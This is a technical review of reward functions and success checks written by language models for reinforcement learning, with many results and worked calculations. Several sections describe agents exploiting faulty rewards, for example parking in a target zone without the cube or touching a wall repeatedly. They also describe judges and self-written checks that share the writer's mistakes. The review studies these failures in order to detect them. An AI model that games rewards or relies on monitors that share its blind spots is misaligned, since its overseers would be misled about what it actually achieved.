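The researchers treat the 79% agreement between people as an upper limit for the judge, but a judge could exceed it. If each pair has a right answer and people make independent mistakes, two people who are each right 88% of the time will agree on 79% of pairs, while a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 88%. On the same assumptions, the model, which agrees with people on 74% of pairs, is right about 82% of the time, but only 67% of the time from video alone.

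Many random mistakes won't change the ranking, because each agent appears in four comparisons. Consistent mistakes are more serious. If a judge never notices a particular kind of dangerous driving, and that driving makes the car faster, the judge will favour it in every round, and the next rewards will build on the winner.

### Scoring each part of an instruction

Lee and colleagues introduced RDA in June 2026. It uses a vision-language model to score agents one at a time. They built it to deal with successes like that of Eureka's humanoid, which got a package to its target by throwing it. Eureka's feedback is numerical and can fail to distinguish a throw from a push.

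RDA first has GPT-5 split the instruction into subtasks. The package instruction was to walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal, and GPT-5 split this into seven subtasks. RDA then writes rewards with components for the subtasks and trains a policy on each reward.

The model looks at a series of images from each recorded run and scores each subtask 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success or 0 for failure, with an explanation. The prompt also includes an instruction to watch for unintended strategies, such as crawling instead of walking. The reward with the highest average score is chosen. Before writing the next batch of rewards, the model may reword one subtask that contributed to a problem.

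In one round, the humanoid leaned its torso against the package and pushed. The package reached the goal, so a success check would have passed the run. The judge gave 0.5 for the subtask of placing both hands on the package, since the hands made only weak contact. The model changed the subtask to require contact with both hands throughout, and added a matching factor to the reward:

$$R_{\text{push}} = (\text{forward progress}) \times \min(\text{left-hand contact},\ \text{right-hand contact}).$$

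With one hand fully on the package and the other off it, the average contact is 0.5 but the minimum is 0, so the robot gets no reward for moving the package that way.

Lee and colleagues measured both success and alignment, meaning how well the behaviour matched the instruction. On the package task, RDA's policies reached full success early in the search, when their alignment was only 0.30. Their alignment then rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

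| Tasks | Measure | Human dense reward | Eureka | RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| | Success | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Alignment | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| | Success | 0.08 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.42 |

Most of the improvement in alignment came from analyzing recorded runs. On two of the tasks, plugging in a charger and moving the package, Eureka had an average alignment of 0.31. Starting each policy from the best earlier one raised it to 0.35, and adding the analysis of recorded runs raised it to 0.82. Splitting the instruction into subtasks added only 0.02, but it also raised success from 0.83 to 1.

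However, the alignment scores came from another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, which rated five videos of each policy. RDA had spent five rounds choosing rewards based on a similar model's judgments, and Eureka had not. If both models overlook the same flaws, RDA's lead will partly reflect its ability to get high ratings from such models. Ratings from a panel of people would have been a fairer test.

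The judge is also less independent of the reward than it appears, because its prompt includes the reward code and the value of each component during the run, with instructions to use them as evidence. In the package run, it cited hand-contact values of 0.14 and 0.25. If the code had measured contact wrongly, the same error could have affected its verdict.

RDA also relies on a definition of success. It never ranks rewards by success rate, but its prompts include the simulator's success condition, and the rewards include a large bonus for meeting it. RDA is therefore good evidence that a judge can improve how a robot does a task that already has a success check, but it doesn't show whether the method works on a task without one.

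Averaging over subtasks can also select the wrong reward. Suppose one robot completes six of seven subtasks perfectly but never delivers the package, and another completes four perfectly and three partially, including the delivery. The first scores 6/7, or 0.86, and the second 5.5/7, or 0.79, so RDA keeps the first robot's reward even though that robot failed the task. Rewards for different subtasks can also conflict during training. In a basketball task, rewards for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it.

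*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found RDA less consistent on tasks where success depends on things like contact force, which a judge cannot see and so cannot score.

### Metrics that the model writes for itself

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, November 2025) has the language model write the fitness function as well. Its system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a written description of the robot and a one-sentence goal, without the simulator's source code.

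In LEARN-Opt, the model writes eight rewards, and the system trains a policy on each and records its states and actions as a table of numbers. The model then reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a metric. In a separate step, it writes one function to calculate the metric from the table and another to rank the candidates by it. The system does this three times to get three independent rankings, then selects the reward that ranks first most often. It keeps the same three sets of functions for the next five rounds of revision, so it can judge new candidates without calling the model again.

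Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano. They scored the final rewards with metrics they wrote by hand, averaging over four new training runs. Eureka and a variant of LEARN-Opt also used these metrics during their searches.

| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt with supplied metric, average | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
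|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

The best of LEARN-Opt's ten rewards beat the simulator's default reward on four of five tasks, and Eureka's best on three. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that the method can match Eureka without anyone defining success, as long as the user runs it several times and takes the best result.

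But they used their handwritten metrics to find the best result. A user without such a metric can't tell which of the ten rewards is best, and should expect a result closer to the average, which was worse than the default reward on every task. The user could use the model's own metrics to choose among the ten, but the table doesn't show how well that would work.

Supplying the handwritten metric helped a lot on the quadcopter and ant tasks, made little difference on the humanoid and cabinet tasks, and came with a worse average on pole balancing. So the model's own metrics were sometimes nearly as useful as human ones. This is less impressive because these five goals, unlike good sportsmanship, nearly specify their metrics. "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible" implies measuring average forward speed, and the description of the pole task even explains that upright means an angle of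 zero.

### What checks the metric

When one model writes both the reward and the metric, it can make the same mistake in both. One of the Text2Reward programs described earlier aimed 2 centimetres too low when lifting a cube, a mistake that a handwritten success check can expose. If the same model had written a metric with the same wrong target, the search would have reported complete success.

LEARN-Opt tests whether its metrics run, but this can't detect a metric that measures the wrong thing. Voting among three rankings helps only if their mistakes are independent. If each independently had a 20% chance of ranking the worse of two rewards higher, the majority would be wrong about 10% of the time. But if their mistakes all came from the same misreading of the goal, the majority would be wrong as often as any one of them.

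Cardenoso and Caarls compared the vote with their handwritten metrics on 150 sets of candidates from three of the tasks. The vote matched the handwritten choice more often with three rankings than with one, and further rankings added little. Agreement fell when each ranking combined more metrics. The test shows that voting removes some errors, but it was possible only because those tasks had human-written metrics.

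Using a different model for the evaluation may make shared mistakes less likely. Cardenoso and Caarls kept GPT-4.1-nano as the reward writer but used the larger GPT-4.1-mini for the evaluation. This combination produced a reward that beat the default on the humanoid task, which none of the single models they tried had done. However, the larger model may just have written better metrics, and the two models could still share mistakes because they come from the same company.

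Self-written metrics are easier to check than a model that judges videos, because they are short programs that a person can read before the search starts, and they give the same answer every time. A person could also label a few recorded runs as good or bad and check that the metric ranks them correctly. Twenty labels would take far less effort than REvolve's 1,400 comparisons, and would have caught the cube error if one of the runs had stopped 2 centimetres short. These labels would not catch an exploit that first appears later in the search, so someone would have to label new runs as the policies change.

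## Open-ended tasks and tasks invented by the model

In the work described so far, a person chose each task. An agent meant to learn thousands of tasks needs a source of them, and each task needs a reward and a way to check success. Researchers often study this problem in Minecraft, a video game with no score to maximise, in which players explore a world made of blocks, gather materials and build whatever they like.

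### Minecraft tasks with and without a success check

*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divides 3,141 Minecraft tasks by whether a program can tell that the agent has succeeded. For the 1,581 "programmatic" tasks, such as crafting a gold pickaxe or surviving for a set number of days, a function reads the state of the game and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The other 1,560 tasks, called "creative", have no such function. One example is building a haunted house with a zombie inside. The researchers thought of 216 creative tasks themselves, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated 302 with GPT-3.

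A success check gives only a sparse reward, but Fan and colleagues wrote dense rewards for just a few of the programmatic tasks because of the work involved. Instead, they trained a neural network, MineCLIP, on narrated YouTube videos to measure how well a 16-frame clip matches a written description. The agent's reward is the strength of the match. Agents trained this way hunted cows successfully 84% of the time, compared with 48% for a hand-written reward, but sheared sheep successfully only 12% of the time, compared with 52%.

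The highest success rate on a creative task was 98%, for laying carpet. But MineCLIP both supplied the reward and estimated the success rates. If it scored some other scene as a carpet, the agent would learn to produce that scene and the success rate would go up. Fan and colleagues found good agreement, however, between MineCLIP and human judges on the tasks they compared.

### What the BASALT winners used in place of a reward

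BASALT, a competition that ran in 2021 and 2022, relied on people to judge success. Its four Minecraft tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall, pen animals and build a village house, and none had a reward function. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021) gives the official wording of the waterfall and house tasks. In the first, the agent must make a beautiful waterfall and then move to a spot where it can take a scenic picture of it. In the second, it must build a house in the style of the village, in an appropriate place, without harming the village.

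*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and picked the better one. A rating system similar to Elo turned thousands of these choices into scores, which ranked the finished agents. To train the agents, teams had recordings of people doing the tasks, up to four days of computing and up to ten hours of human feedback.

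Simply copying the recordings worked badly. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) reports that the organisers' imitation agent learned to walk up to waterfalls but usually didn't make any, presumably because placing water is a tiny fraction of what people do in the recordings. The winning teams found various ways round such problems. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 entries.

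| Place | Team | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, first | KAIROS | Hand-written scripts, an image classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images, and imitation for moving around |
| 2021, second | Obsidian | Imitation that infers the value of each action from the recordings |
| 2021, third | NotYourRL | Imitation, after the team dropped a learned reward |
| 2022, first | GoUp | Hand-written scripts, object detectors and a pretrained model for moving around |
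| 2022, second | UniTeam | Copying the actions from the most similar moment in the recordings |
| 2022, third | voggite | Imitation with extra weight on rare but important actions |

No winning team trained its final agent on an explicit reward function. NotYourRL tried, using a network that predicted which of two clips was better. The network was right more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training the agent with it did not visibly improve the agent. The team was short of time and labelled the clips by rule, ranking human play above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. A network can do well on those labels by recognising human play, without learning anything about the task.

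In 2022 two teams, KAIROS and KABasalt, learned rewards from preferences between clips. They scored −0.36 and −0.38, just below the imitation baseline's −0.32. These scores are weak evidence against learned rewards, because KABasalt also had to deal with incompatible software. The winner scored 0.73, and two expert human players scored 2.17 and 2.43.

People also struggle to compare agents when all of them perform poorly. In 2021 the judges called 80% of pairs a draw. The share fell to between 27% and 44% in 2022, when the agents were better, though the organisers had also switched from contractors to crowd workers.

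### Dense rewards for long Minecraft tasks

It is easy to check whether an agent has found a diamond in Minecraft, but finding one may take tens of thousands of steps. *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 in three roles to write dense rewards for such tasks. The Designer writes the code from a description of the task and a list of variables, such as the distance to the nearest visible block of each type. The Critic reviews the code up to three times. After training, the Analyzer reads the last 32 steps of ten failed runs and suggests changes for the Designer to make.

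The Designer writes two functions, one for final success or disaster and one for progress, but only their signs count:

$$R = \operatorname{sgn}(\text{sparse}) + 0.1\,\operatorname{sgn}(\text{dense}).$$

This prevents GPT-4 from giving one component a huge weight by mistake, but small rewards can still add up. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, an agent that received 0.1 on every step forever would collect a discounted total of 10, ten times the reward for finding a diamond.

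The first reward function for the diamond task rewarded the agent for moving, so it paced back and forth. The Designer changed the code to reward reaching new places. The agent then kept dying in lava, so the Designer added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent responded by looking up or down until the lava was out of sight, which left it unable to explore. A third revision limited how far it could tilt its view, and the agent learned to turn left or right and go around the lava.

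The table shows success rates on three tasks. All the reinforcement learning started from the imitation policy in the first column.

| Task | Imitation only | Sparse reward | MineCLIP reward | Auto MC-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find diamond ore underground | 38.9% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 45.2% |
| Reach a tree on the plains | 2.5% | 4.3% | 65.6% | 73.4% |
| Reach a cow on the plains | 22.4% | 12.6% | 44.9% | 56.3% |

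Training on the sparse reward made the agent worse at two of the three tasks. In the diamond task it often got stuck, for example by staring upwards, which kept it from breaking the blocks in its way.

GPT-4's first drafts were not good enough either. With the Designer alone, the agent found diamond ore 35.1% of the time, less than before the training. Adding the Critic raised this to 40.5%, adding the Analyzer instead raised it to 43.1%, and adding both raised it to 45.2%. Li and colleagues explain that the Critic can catch errors such as code that penalises "magma" when the game's word is "lava", which runs without an error message but never applies the penalty.

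They also tested the whole sequence from an empty inventory to a diamond, which includes gathering wood and making tools. Success rose from 28.8% to 36.5% for agents that started in a forest, and from 0% to 28.1% for those that started on plains. Human players succeed about 50% of the time.

### How OMNI-EPIC invents tasks

Auto MC-Reward still needs people to choose each task and define success. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, handed both jobs to language models. Their system extends *OMNI* (2023), which used a language model's sense of what people find interesting to choose an agent's next task. OMNI-EPIC also writes the world in which the task takes place. It works as follows:

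1. An archive stores every task so far as a description and a program, with a note of whether an agent learned it. The archive starts with three descriptions written by people.
2. Claude 3 Opus reads up to five learned and five failed tasks that resemble one another, and describes a new task. The prompt asks for something interesting that the robot could learn next.
3. Claude then writes the simulated world, the reward, the conditions for ending a run and a separate success check. If the code crashes, it gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.
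4. GPT-4o compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different.
5. A simulated wheeled robot with six possible actions trains for two million steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. It starts from the policy for the most similar task that an agent has already learned.
6. The success check decides whether the robot has learned the task. If not, a model may revise the environment, for instance by changing the reward or simplifying the world. The task then goes into the archive as a success or a failure.

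In one run the agents learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and the filter rejected one as uninteresting. A robot that had learned to cross a bridge with moving segments went on to cross one that also had gaps. In five repetitions with 25 tasks each, the median share of tasks learned was 63.2% when training started from earlier policies and 36.8% when every policy started from scratch.

The archive of failed tasks also seems to help. When Faldor and colleagues left failed tasks out of the prompt, Claude proposed similar ones again and the agents learned only seven tasks. When they removed the instruction to consider what the robot could learn, the agents learned none. Each result comes from a single run. The researchers also generated 200 tasks without training any agents, which shows how varied the ideas are but not whether a robot could learn them.

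These success figures all come from checks that the model wrote. To test the checks, the researchers showed videos of the robot to 50 people, whose judgments agreed with the checks 72.7% of the time. If the same rate held for the 22 trained tasks in the run above, the checks would be wrong about six of them, and the robot could have learned anywhere from 10 to 22. Some of the disagreement may come from viewers' mistakes, since they spent less than a minute on each judgment.

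### Later systems

In *CODE-SHARP*, Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026) keep the world fixed and have a model invent skills for it. Each skill is a program with a success condition and a list of prerequisites that point to earlier skills. For example, an agent needs stone to make a stone pickaxe. If it has none, the program switches the goal to mining stone, and then to making a wooden pickaxe if mining stone requires one. The agent earns reward for whichever skill is active, so the model only has to specify the last step of each new skill.

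A second model call filters the proposals, and a skill enters the archive only if a trial training run raises its success rate by at least five percentage points. The system also keeps revising old skills, such as one that sent the agent into a dungeon to fight before it had made a sword. In its longest runs, the system invented an average of 90 skills and found about 20 improved versions, which raised success on the revised skills from 24.3% to 41.0%.

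Some revisions may only have made a sound skill easier to learn, so the figure of 20 is not a count of faulty skills. The revisions also change the prerequisites, and the system keeps a revision if the agent then meets the skill's own success condition more often. This process can repair a reward that is too hard to earn, but it does not detect a success condition that is too easy to meet.

Other systems write whole environments. In *Octax* (2025) a model writes a small arcade game together with the functions that read its score and detect when it ends. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses a model to write variations of a survival game as intermediate steps towards the full version. *RLAnything* (2026) adapts the tasks, the policy and a learned reward model together, for agents that are themselves language models.

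In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write games in JavaScript, including imitations of 24 existing ones. An automatic test runs each game, confirms that it produces proper observations, and checks that playing the same random actions twice gives identical results. Every game passed on the first attempt. But a game with the wrong rules can still be repeatable, and the researchers note that playing a game may reveal differences from the intended design.

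### When the task, reward and check share a mistake

When a model writes the task, the reward and the success check, it can make the same mistake in all three, as it can with self-written metrics. Faldor and colleagues published the code for many of their tasks, and several of those tasks contain this kind of mistake.

| Task | What the description asks for | What passes the success check |
|---|---|---|
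| Cube | Push a cube into a target zone | The robot is within 3 metres of the zone's centre, wherever the cube is |
| Wall | Push a box against a wall, climb onto it and jump on top of the wall | The robot touches any part of the wall |
| Dominoes | Push a domino and start a chain reaction | At least one domino is moving downwards |
| Construction site | Put 15 pieces of debris in the right bins and return to the start | Every piece has touched the right bin, and the robot is back near the start |

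In each case the reward has the same fault as the check. In the cube program, a variable named for the cube's distance from the zone holds the robot's distance instead. The reward and the check both call the function that calculates this distance, so a robot that ignores the cube and parks in the zone earns 5 extra points per step and counts as successful. In the wall task, the robot gets 10 points each time it makes new contact with the wall, so it can earn them repeatedly by backing off and touching the wall again.

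The construction site has a third fault, in the world itself. Its bins are solid blocks, so nothing can go inside them. The reward pays when a piece of debris touches its block, and the success check reads the record that the reward code keeps. World, reward and check all agree with one another, and none of them matches the description. (This task comes from the run without training, so no robot had the chance to exploit it.)

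These four examples were picked for their faults, so they don't show how common such faults are. But they do weaken one argument for the design. Faldor and colleagues expect the success check to be less open to reward hacking because the agent never trains on it. That argument holds when the reward function and the success check have different faults. If both accept a touch of the wall, training on the reward produces behaviour that passes the check.

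Keeping only the tasks that agents learn can increase the share of tasks with faulty checks. Suppose a model writes 100 tasks, of which 80 have sound checks and 20 have checks that are too easy. If agents learn half of the sound tasks and pass 90% of the easy checks, the archive contains 40 real successes and 18 false ones. The share of tasks with faulty checks has risen from 20% to 31%. Later tasks then build on skills that the agents may not have.

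### Independent judges, human checks and outside goals

A separate judge that watches the robot could catch some of these errors. A viewer who had only the task description and a video would notice a cube outside the target zone. Faldor and colleagues tried a vision-language model in this role in 2024 but found it too inaccurate. Newer models may well do better. The researchers' prompt also included the environment's code, which could lead a judge to accept the code's definition of success.

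A judge helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the task. Suppose it catches 80% of the 18 false successes above and wrongly rejects 10% of the 40 real ones. The share of accepted successes that are false then falls from 31% to 9%. If the judge misses half of the false successes because it shares the writer's misunderstanding, and catches 80% of the others, the share falls only to 23%. Tayal and colleagues report the same problem in language models that criticise their own output. Correction gets worse when the critic overlooks the same kinds of errors as the generator, and several models with shared biases merely agree with one another.

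People can check a sample instead. If a reviewer watches 20 randomly chosen successes and finds nothing wrong, the share of false successes could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. For a system like OMNI-EPIC, though, there is little reason to check only a sample, because the viewers in its study received $0.25 per judgment, while training for each task took an hour on two graphics processors.

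Truong and colleagues trained agents faster, reaching about a million agent decisions per second on a machine with four H100 processors. At that rate, two million steps take about two seconds, so watching the results would take far longer than producing them. Their games also run in a web browser, so a person can try one before any training starts. This should reveal a task that is impossible or plainly wrong, but probably not one that is too easy to cheat. For example, someone playing the cube task honestly would push the cube into the zone, follow it in and see a success recorded.

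Researchers can also test the agent on goals that the model did not help write. Bornemann and colleagues did this with 22 achievements from Craftax-Classic, a two-dimensional survival game, after removing every mention of them from the material the model saw. For each achievement, they told the agent to perform the model-invented skill with the most similar name. It succeeded 67.2% of the time on average, compared with 39.2% for an agent trained with *OMNI*. On 98 kitchen tasks they wrote for a household simulator, the average success rate was 56.1%, but only 6.9% for tasks with four or more steps.

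The agent could hardly have done so well in Craftax if many of the invented skills had rewarded the wrong thing. Its performance is better evidence than any success rate under the model's own checks, but it covers only skills that someone had already thought of. In a larger version of the game, the model invented a skill of placing a torch at the edge of the light in a dark mine, which led the agent to explore by extending the lit area. Bornemann and colleagues single this skill out as unexpected and innovative, and there may be no existing achievement to test such a skill against.

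## Testing a finished reward against the intended goal

The usual way to test a reward function is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and points out that it can reject a good reward if the learning algorithm fails to optimise it, and can also accept a bad one. For example, suppose a user prefers three outcomes in the order A, B, C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A either way, so nobody notices the mistake until A is unavailable. The method also requires a training run for each reward, so researchers have looked for tests they can run earlier.

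### Ranking recorded runs before training

A person who can't write a formula for good driving can often say which of two drives was better. Knox and colleagues' check that a crash shouldn't outscore a parked car is one such comparison. Muslimani and colleagues turned the idea into a number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. Someone compares pairs of recorded runs, the reward function scores the same runs, and the coefficient measures how often the two agree:

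$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ties. The score is a version of Kendall's tau, which Booth and colleagues used to compare rankings of rewards. Without ties, it simplifies to $(P-Q)/(P+Q)$, so a reward that agrees with a person on 8 comparisons out of 10 scores $(8-2)/10 = 0.6$. Full agreement gives 1, full disagreement gives −1, and a reward that returns random numbers scores about 0.

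The test uses only recorded runs, so it needs no reference reward or training. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the result as long as the runs in each pair have the same distribution of starting states and the potential is zero at the end of any run that terminates.

The coefficient weights every mistake equally, although some matter far more than others. Suppose the designer of the cube task ranks four runs as follows and compares this ranking with the rewards from the start of this report.

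| Run, from best to worst | Dense reward, total | Sparse reward, total |
|---|---|---|
| Full two-second hold | 25.5 | 1 |
| Hovers at 19 cm until time runs out | 52.8 | 0 |
| Drops the cube and starts over | 11 | 0 |
| Never moves | 0 | 0 |

The dense reward orders five of the six pairs correctly and scores 0.67. The sparse reward orders three correctly and ties the other three, which gives $3/\sqrt{6 \times 3} = 0.71$. The two coefficients are almost the same, but the policy that the sparse reward ranks highest completes the task. The dense reward's single mistake is to give the top rank to a policy that never completes the task, and training will favor that policy because it earns the most reward.

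Muslimani and colleagues' own example also comes to 0.67. A reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, so a car that crashes one time in ten averages 4 and outranks the parked car. Most people would rank the parked car higher. A safe drive still earns the most, so the mistake would matter only if the agent never learned to drive safely every time.

The result also depends on which runs people compare. Without the hovering run, the dense cube reward would rank the other three perfectly and score 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting different kinds of runs, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. The collection still won't include exploits that no agent has discovered yet.

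### Two studies with practitioners

In a 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water grid. Everyone saw a ranking of 12 runs, supposedly from a domain expert, and had to pick the reward that fitted it better. When they saw only the ranking and the reward functions, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They picked that reward 93% of the time when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and 95% when a chart of the two rankings was added. Their rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a scale of 1 to 7.

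The researchers deliberately included rewards that are hard to judge by eye, so people might do better than 65% on an ordinary choice. The "expert" ranking came from the task's fitness function, which also determined which reward was better, so the coefficient was calculated with perfect information about the goal. A real expert would make mistakes and would need time to rank the runs, and the study didn't count that time.

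In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. They asked eleven practitioners to choose eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must touch down on a pad. One of the researchers had picked the better landing in each of 148 pairs of clips. All participants could see the total reward their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

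| | With the coefficient (6 people) | Without it (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Landings on the pad, average | 63% | 20% |
| Standard error | 18 points | 20 points |
| Weight adjustments per person | 44 | 50 |

The difference is barely statistically significant ($p = 0.042$), and the results were more uneven than the averages suggest. For five people averaging 20%, a standard error of 20 points is about the largest possible. It means that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's reward had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled.

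Even with the coefficient, setting the reward's weights wasn't easy. People who had it changed their weights 44 times, and their rewards did worse than the simulator's default reward, which led to a landing on the pad every time.

Muslimani and colleagues therefore also had a program choose the weights, using a smoothed version of the coefficient as its objective. Agents trained with the resulting rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time. A reward fitted to a set of comparisons will naturally agree with them, so testing it requires fresh comparisons.

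### How many comparisons the test needs

Ten comparisons are too few to tell a good reward from one that matches human judgments by chance. A reward of the second kind would still match on 8 or more of the 10 about 5% of the time. Among ten such rewards, there is a 43% chance that at least one would.

The filter in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, which used the coefficient to pick rewards for training, had this problem. Each round added ten choices by the vision-language judge, so the filter had no choices to use in the first round and only 30 in the fourth. Afterwards, the researchers pooled all 400 choices from their ten searches and checked how well the coefficient predicted which of two rewards would train the agent that the judge preferred. Its predictions were clearly better than guessing only when it was calculated from about 100 choices or more. This result may be optimistic,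 because the choices used to calculate the coefficient came from the same 400 used to test it.

In the food-and-water grid, by contrast, coefficients from 12 runs closely matched those from 1,200. The two findings differ less than they seem to, because ranking 12 runs gives 66 pairwise comparisons, and that ranking contained no errors, unlike the racing judge's choices.

A person can make a hundred comparisons in an hour or two if the clips are short, which is a small effort compared with a search that trains 20 racing agents. The same comparisons can also test every later reward for the task.

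### Testing during training

A reward can rank finished behaviour correctly and still be useless to an agent early in training. In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) test for this by pausing training and copying the half-trained agent. They train each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, then score all the copies on the same measure of success. Since the copies start with the same skills, differences in their scores should come from the rewards.

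On the task of opening a cabinet drawer, either no reward won consistently early in training or the winner was a dense reward that helped the agent get started. Later, a reward closer to the actual task won consistently. A search that tests candidates on weak policies may therefore discard rewards that would have been best late in training.

Wu and colleagues then trained agents on the dense reward for a short warm-up before switching to the second reward. Average success at the end of training was 0.16, against 0.02 for agents trained on the second reward throughout. Both figures are low, and each comes from eight runs. The same warm-up raised peak success from 0.21 to 0.64 with one set of rewards written by language models, but only from 0.15 to 0.21 with another. The researchers don't recommend a fixed schedule.

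This method can test whether a reward suits the learner at a given moment, but not whether it matches the goal, because the method relies on a success measure that someone has already chosen.

### The distance between two rewards

If a trusted reward already exists, a new one can be compared with it directly. Comparing the raw numbers doesn't work, because doubling a reward or adding potential-based terms changes the numbers but not the best policy. Gleave and colleagues' EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance removes these differences.

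The first step converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

$S$, $A$ and $S'$ are a state, an action and a next state drawn at random. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving the current state and adds the discounted average for leaving the next one. If a designer has added a potential $\Phi$, its effects on these terms cancel. The last term removes any constant.

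The second step takes a sample of transitions, meaning single steps from one state to another, and calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance. The distance is 0 when $\rho = 1$, about 0.71 when the rewards are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites. For the wheeled robot and its charger, the base reward and the potential-based version are at distance 0, although their values look quite different. The version that rewards getting closer and never subtracts anything is, as it should be, some distance from the base reward.

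Two rewards can also differ even when they have the same best policy. In one of Gleave and colleagues' grids, two rewards at a distance of 0.27 lead to the same route on a dry floor, but on a slippery floor one of them favours a detour away from a cliff. The rollout method would have missed this difference if it had been run only on the dry floor.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward. If $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ are the best policies under rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and $G_{R_A}$ is the average return under $R_A$, then

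$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A^*) - G_{R_A}(\pi_B^*) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

$\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the reward. $K$, which is at least 1, grows when the sample under-represents the transitions that the two policies make. The limit is loose. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200, but at a distance of 0.2 the formula allows a loss of 320. Even with an ideal sample, the limit is informative only at distances below 0.125.

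The choice of sample can also make the test fail completely. Gleave and colleagues built a maze reward called Mirage that is identical to the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, which gives more reward than the goal.

| Where the sampled transitions come from | Distance of Mirage from the true reward |
|---|---|
| An agent moving at random | 0.017 |
| An expert | 0.00005 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.397 |

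Agents trained on Mirage averaged a return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Distances measured on the expert's runs were the most misleading, because an expert has no reason to go near the spot. Agents trained on a reward learned from preferences did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, yet in the random and expert samples that reward measured as further from the true reward than Mirage did.

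The standard form also has a weakness, because its averages pair states at random, including pairs in which one state could never follow the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a reward learned from data can be badly wrong about transitions unlike those in its training data. Reward code isn't learned from data, but the language model that wrote it probably didn't account for impossible transitions either, such as a cube crossing the room in one step.

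### Revision and the reference reward

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses EPIC to track how a reward changes as a language model revises it. The paper measures the distance between the best reward from each of five rounds and the reference reward, the hand-written one that comes with the environment. It covers four search methods on 14 tasks, with ten searches each.

| | Generated rewards | Random rewards |
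|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | about 0.2, or 0.3 for the Gran Turismo method | 0.65 |
| MuJoCo (mostly simple walkers and swimmers) | 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.74 |

The rewards were fairly close to the reference from the start (a distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92), and revision usually didn't bring them closer. On Meta-World, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten. On MuJoCo, the distance rose for two methods and stayed the same for a third. It fell for the fourth, CARD, mainly because its first rewards on two tasks had been little better than random.

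Closeness didn't predict success either. The rank correlation between a reward's distance and its benchmark score was close to zero, at −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo. The Gran Turismo researchers found much the same when they compared generated rewards with GT Sophy's expert-designed one. The correlation between similarity and finishing position was −0.18, so agents with more similar rewards tended to finish very slightly further forward.

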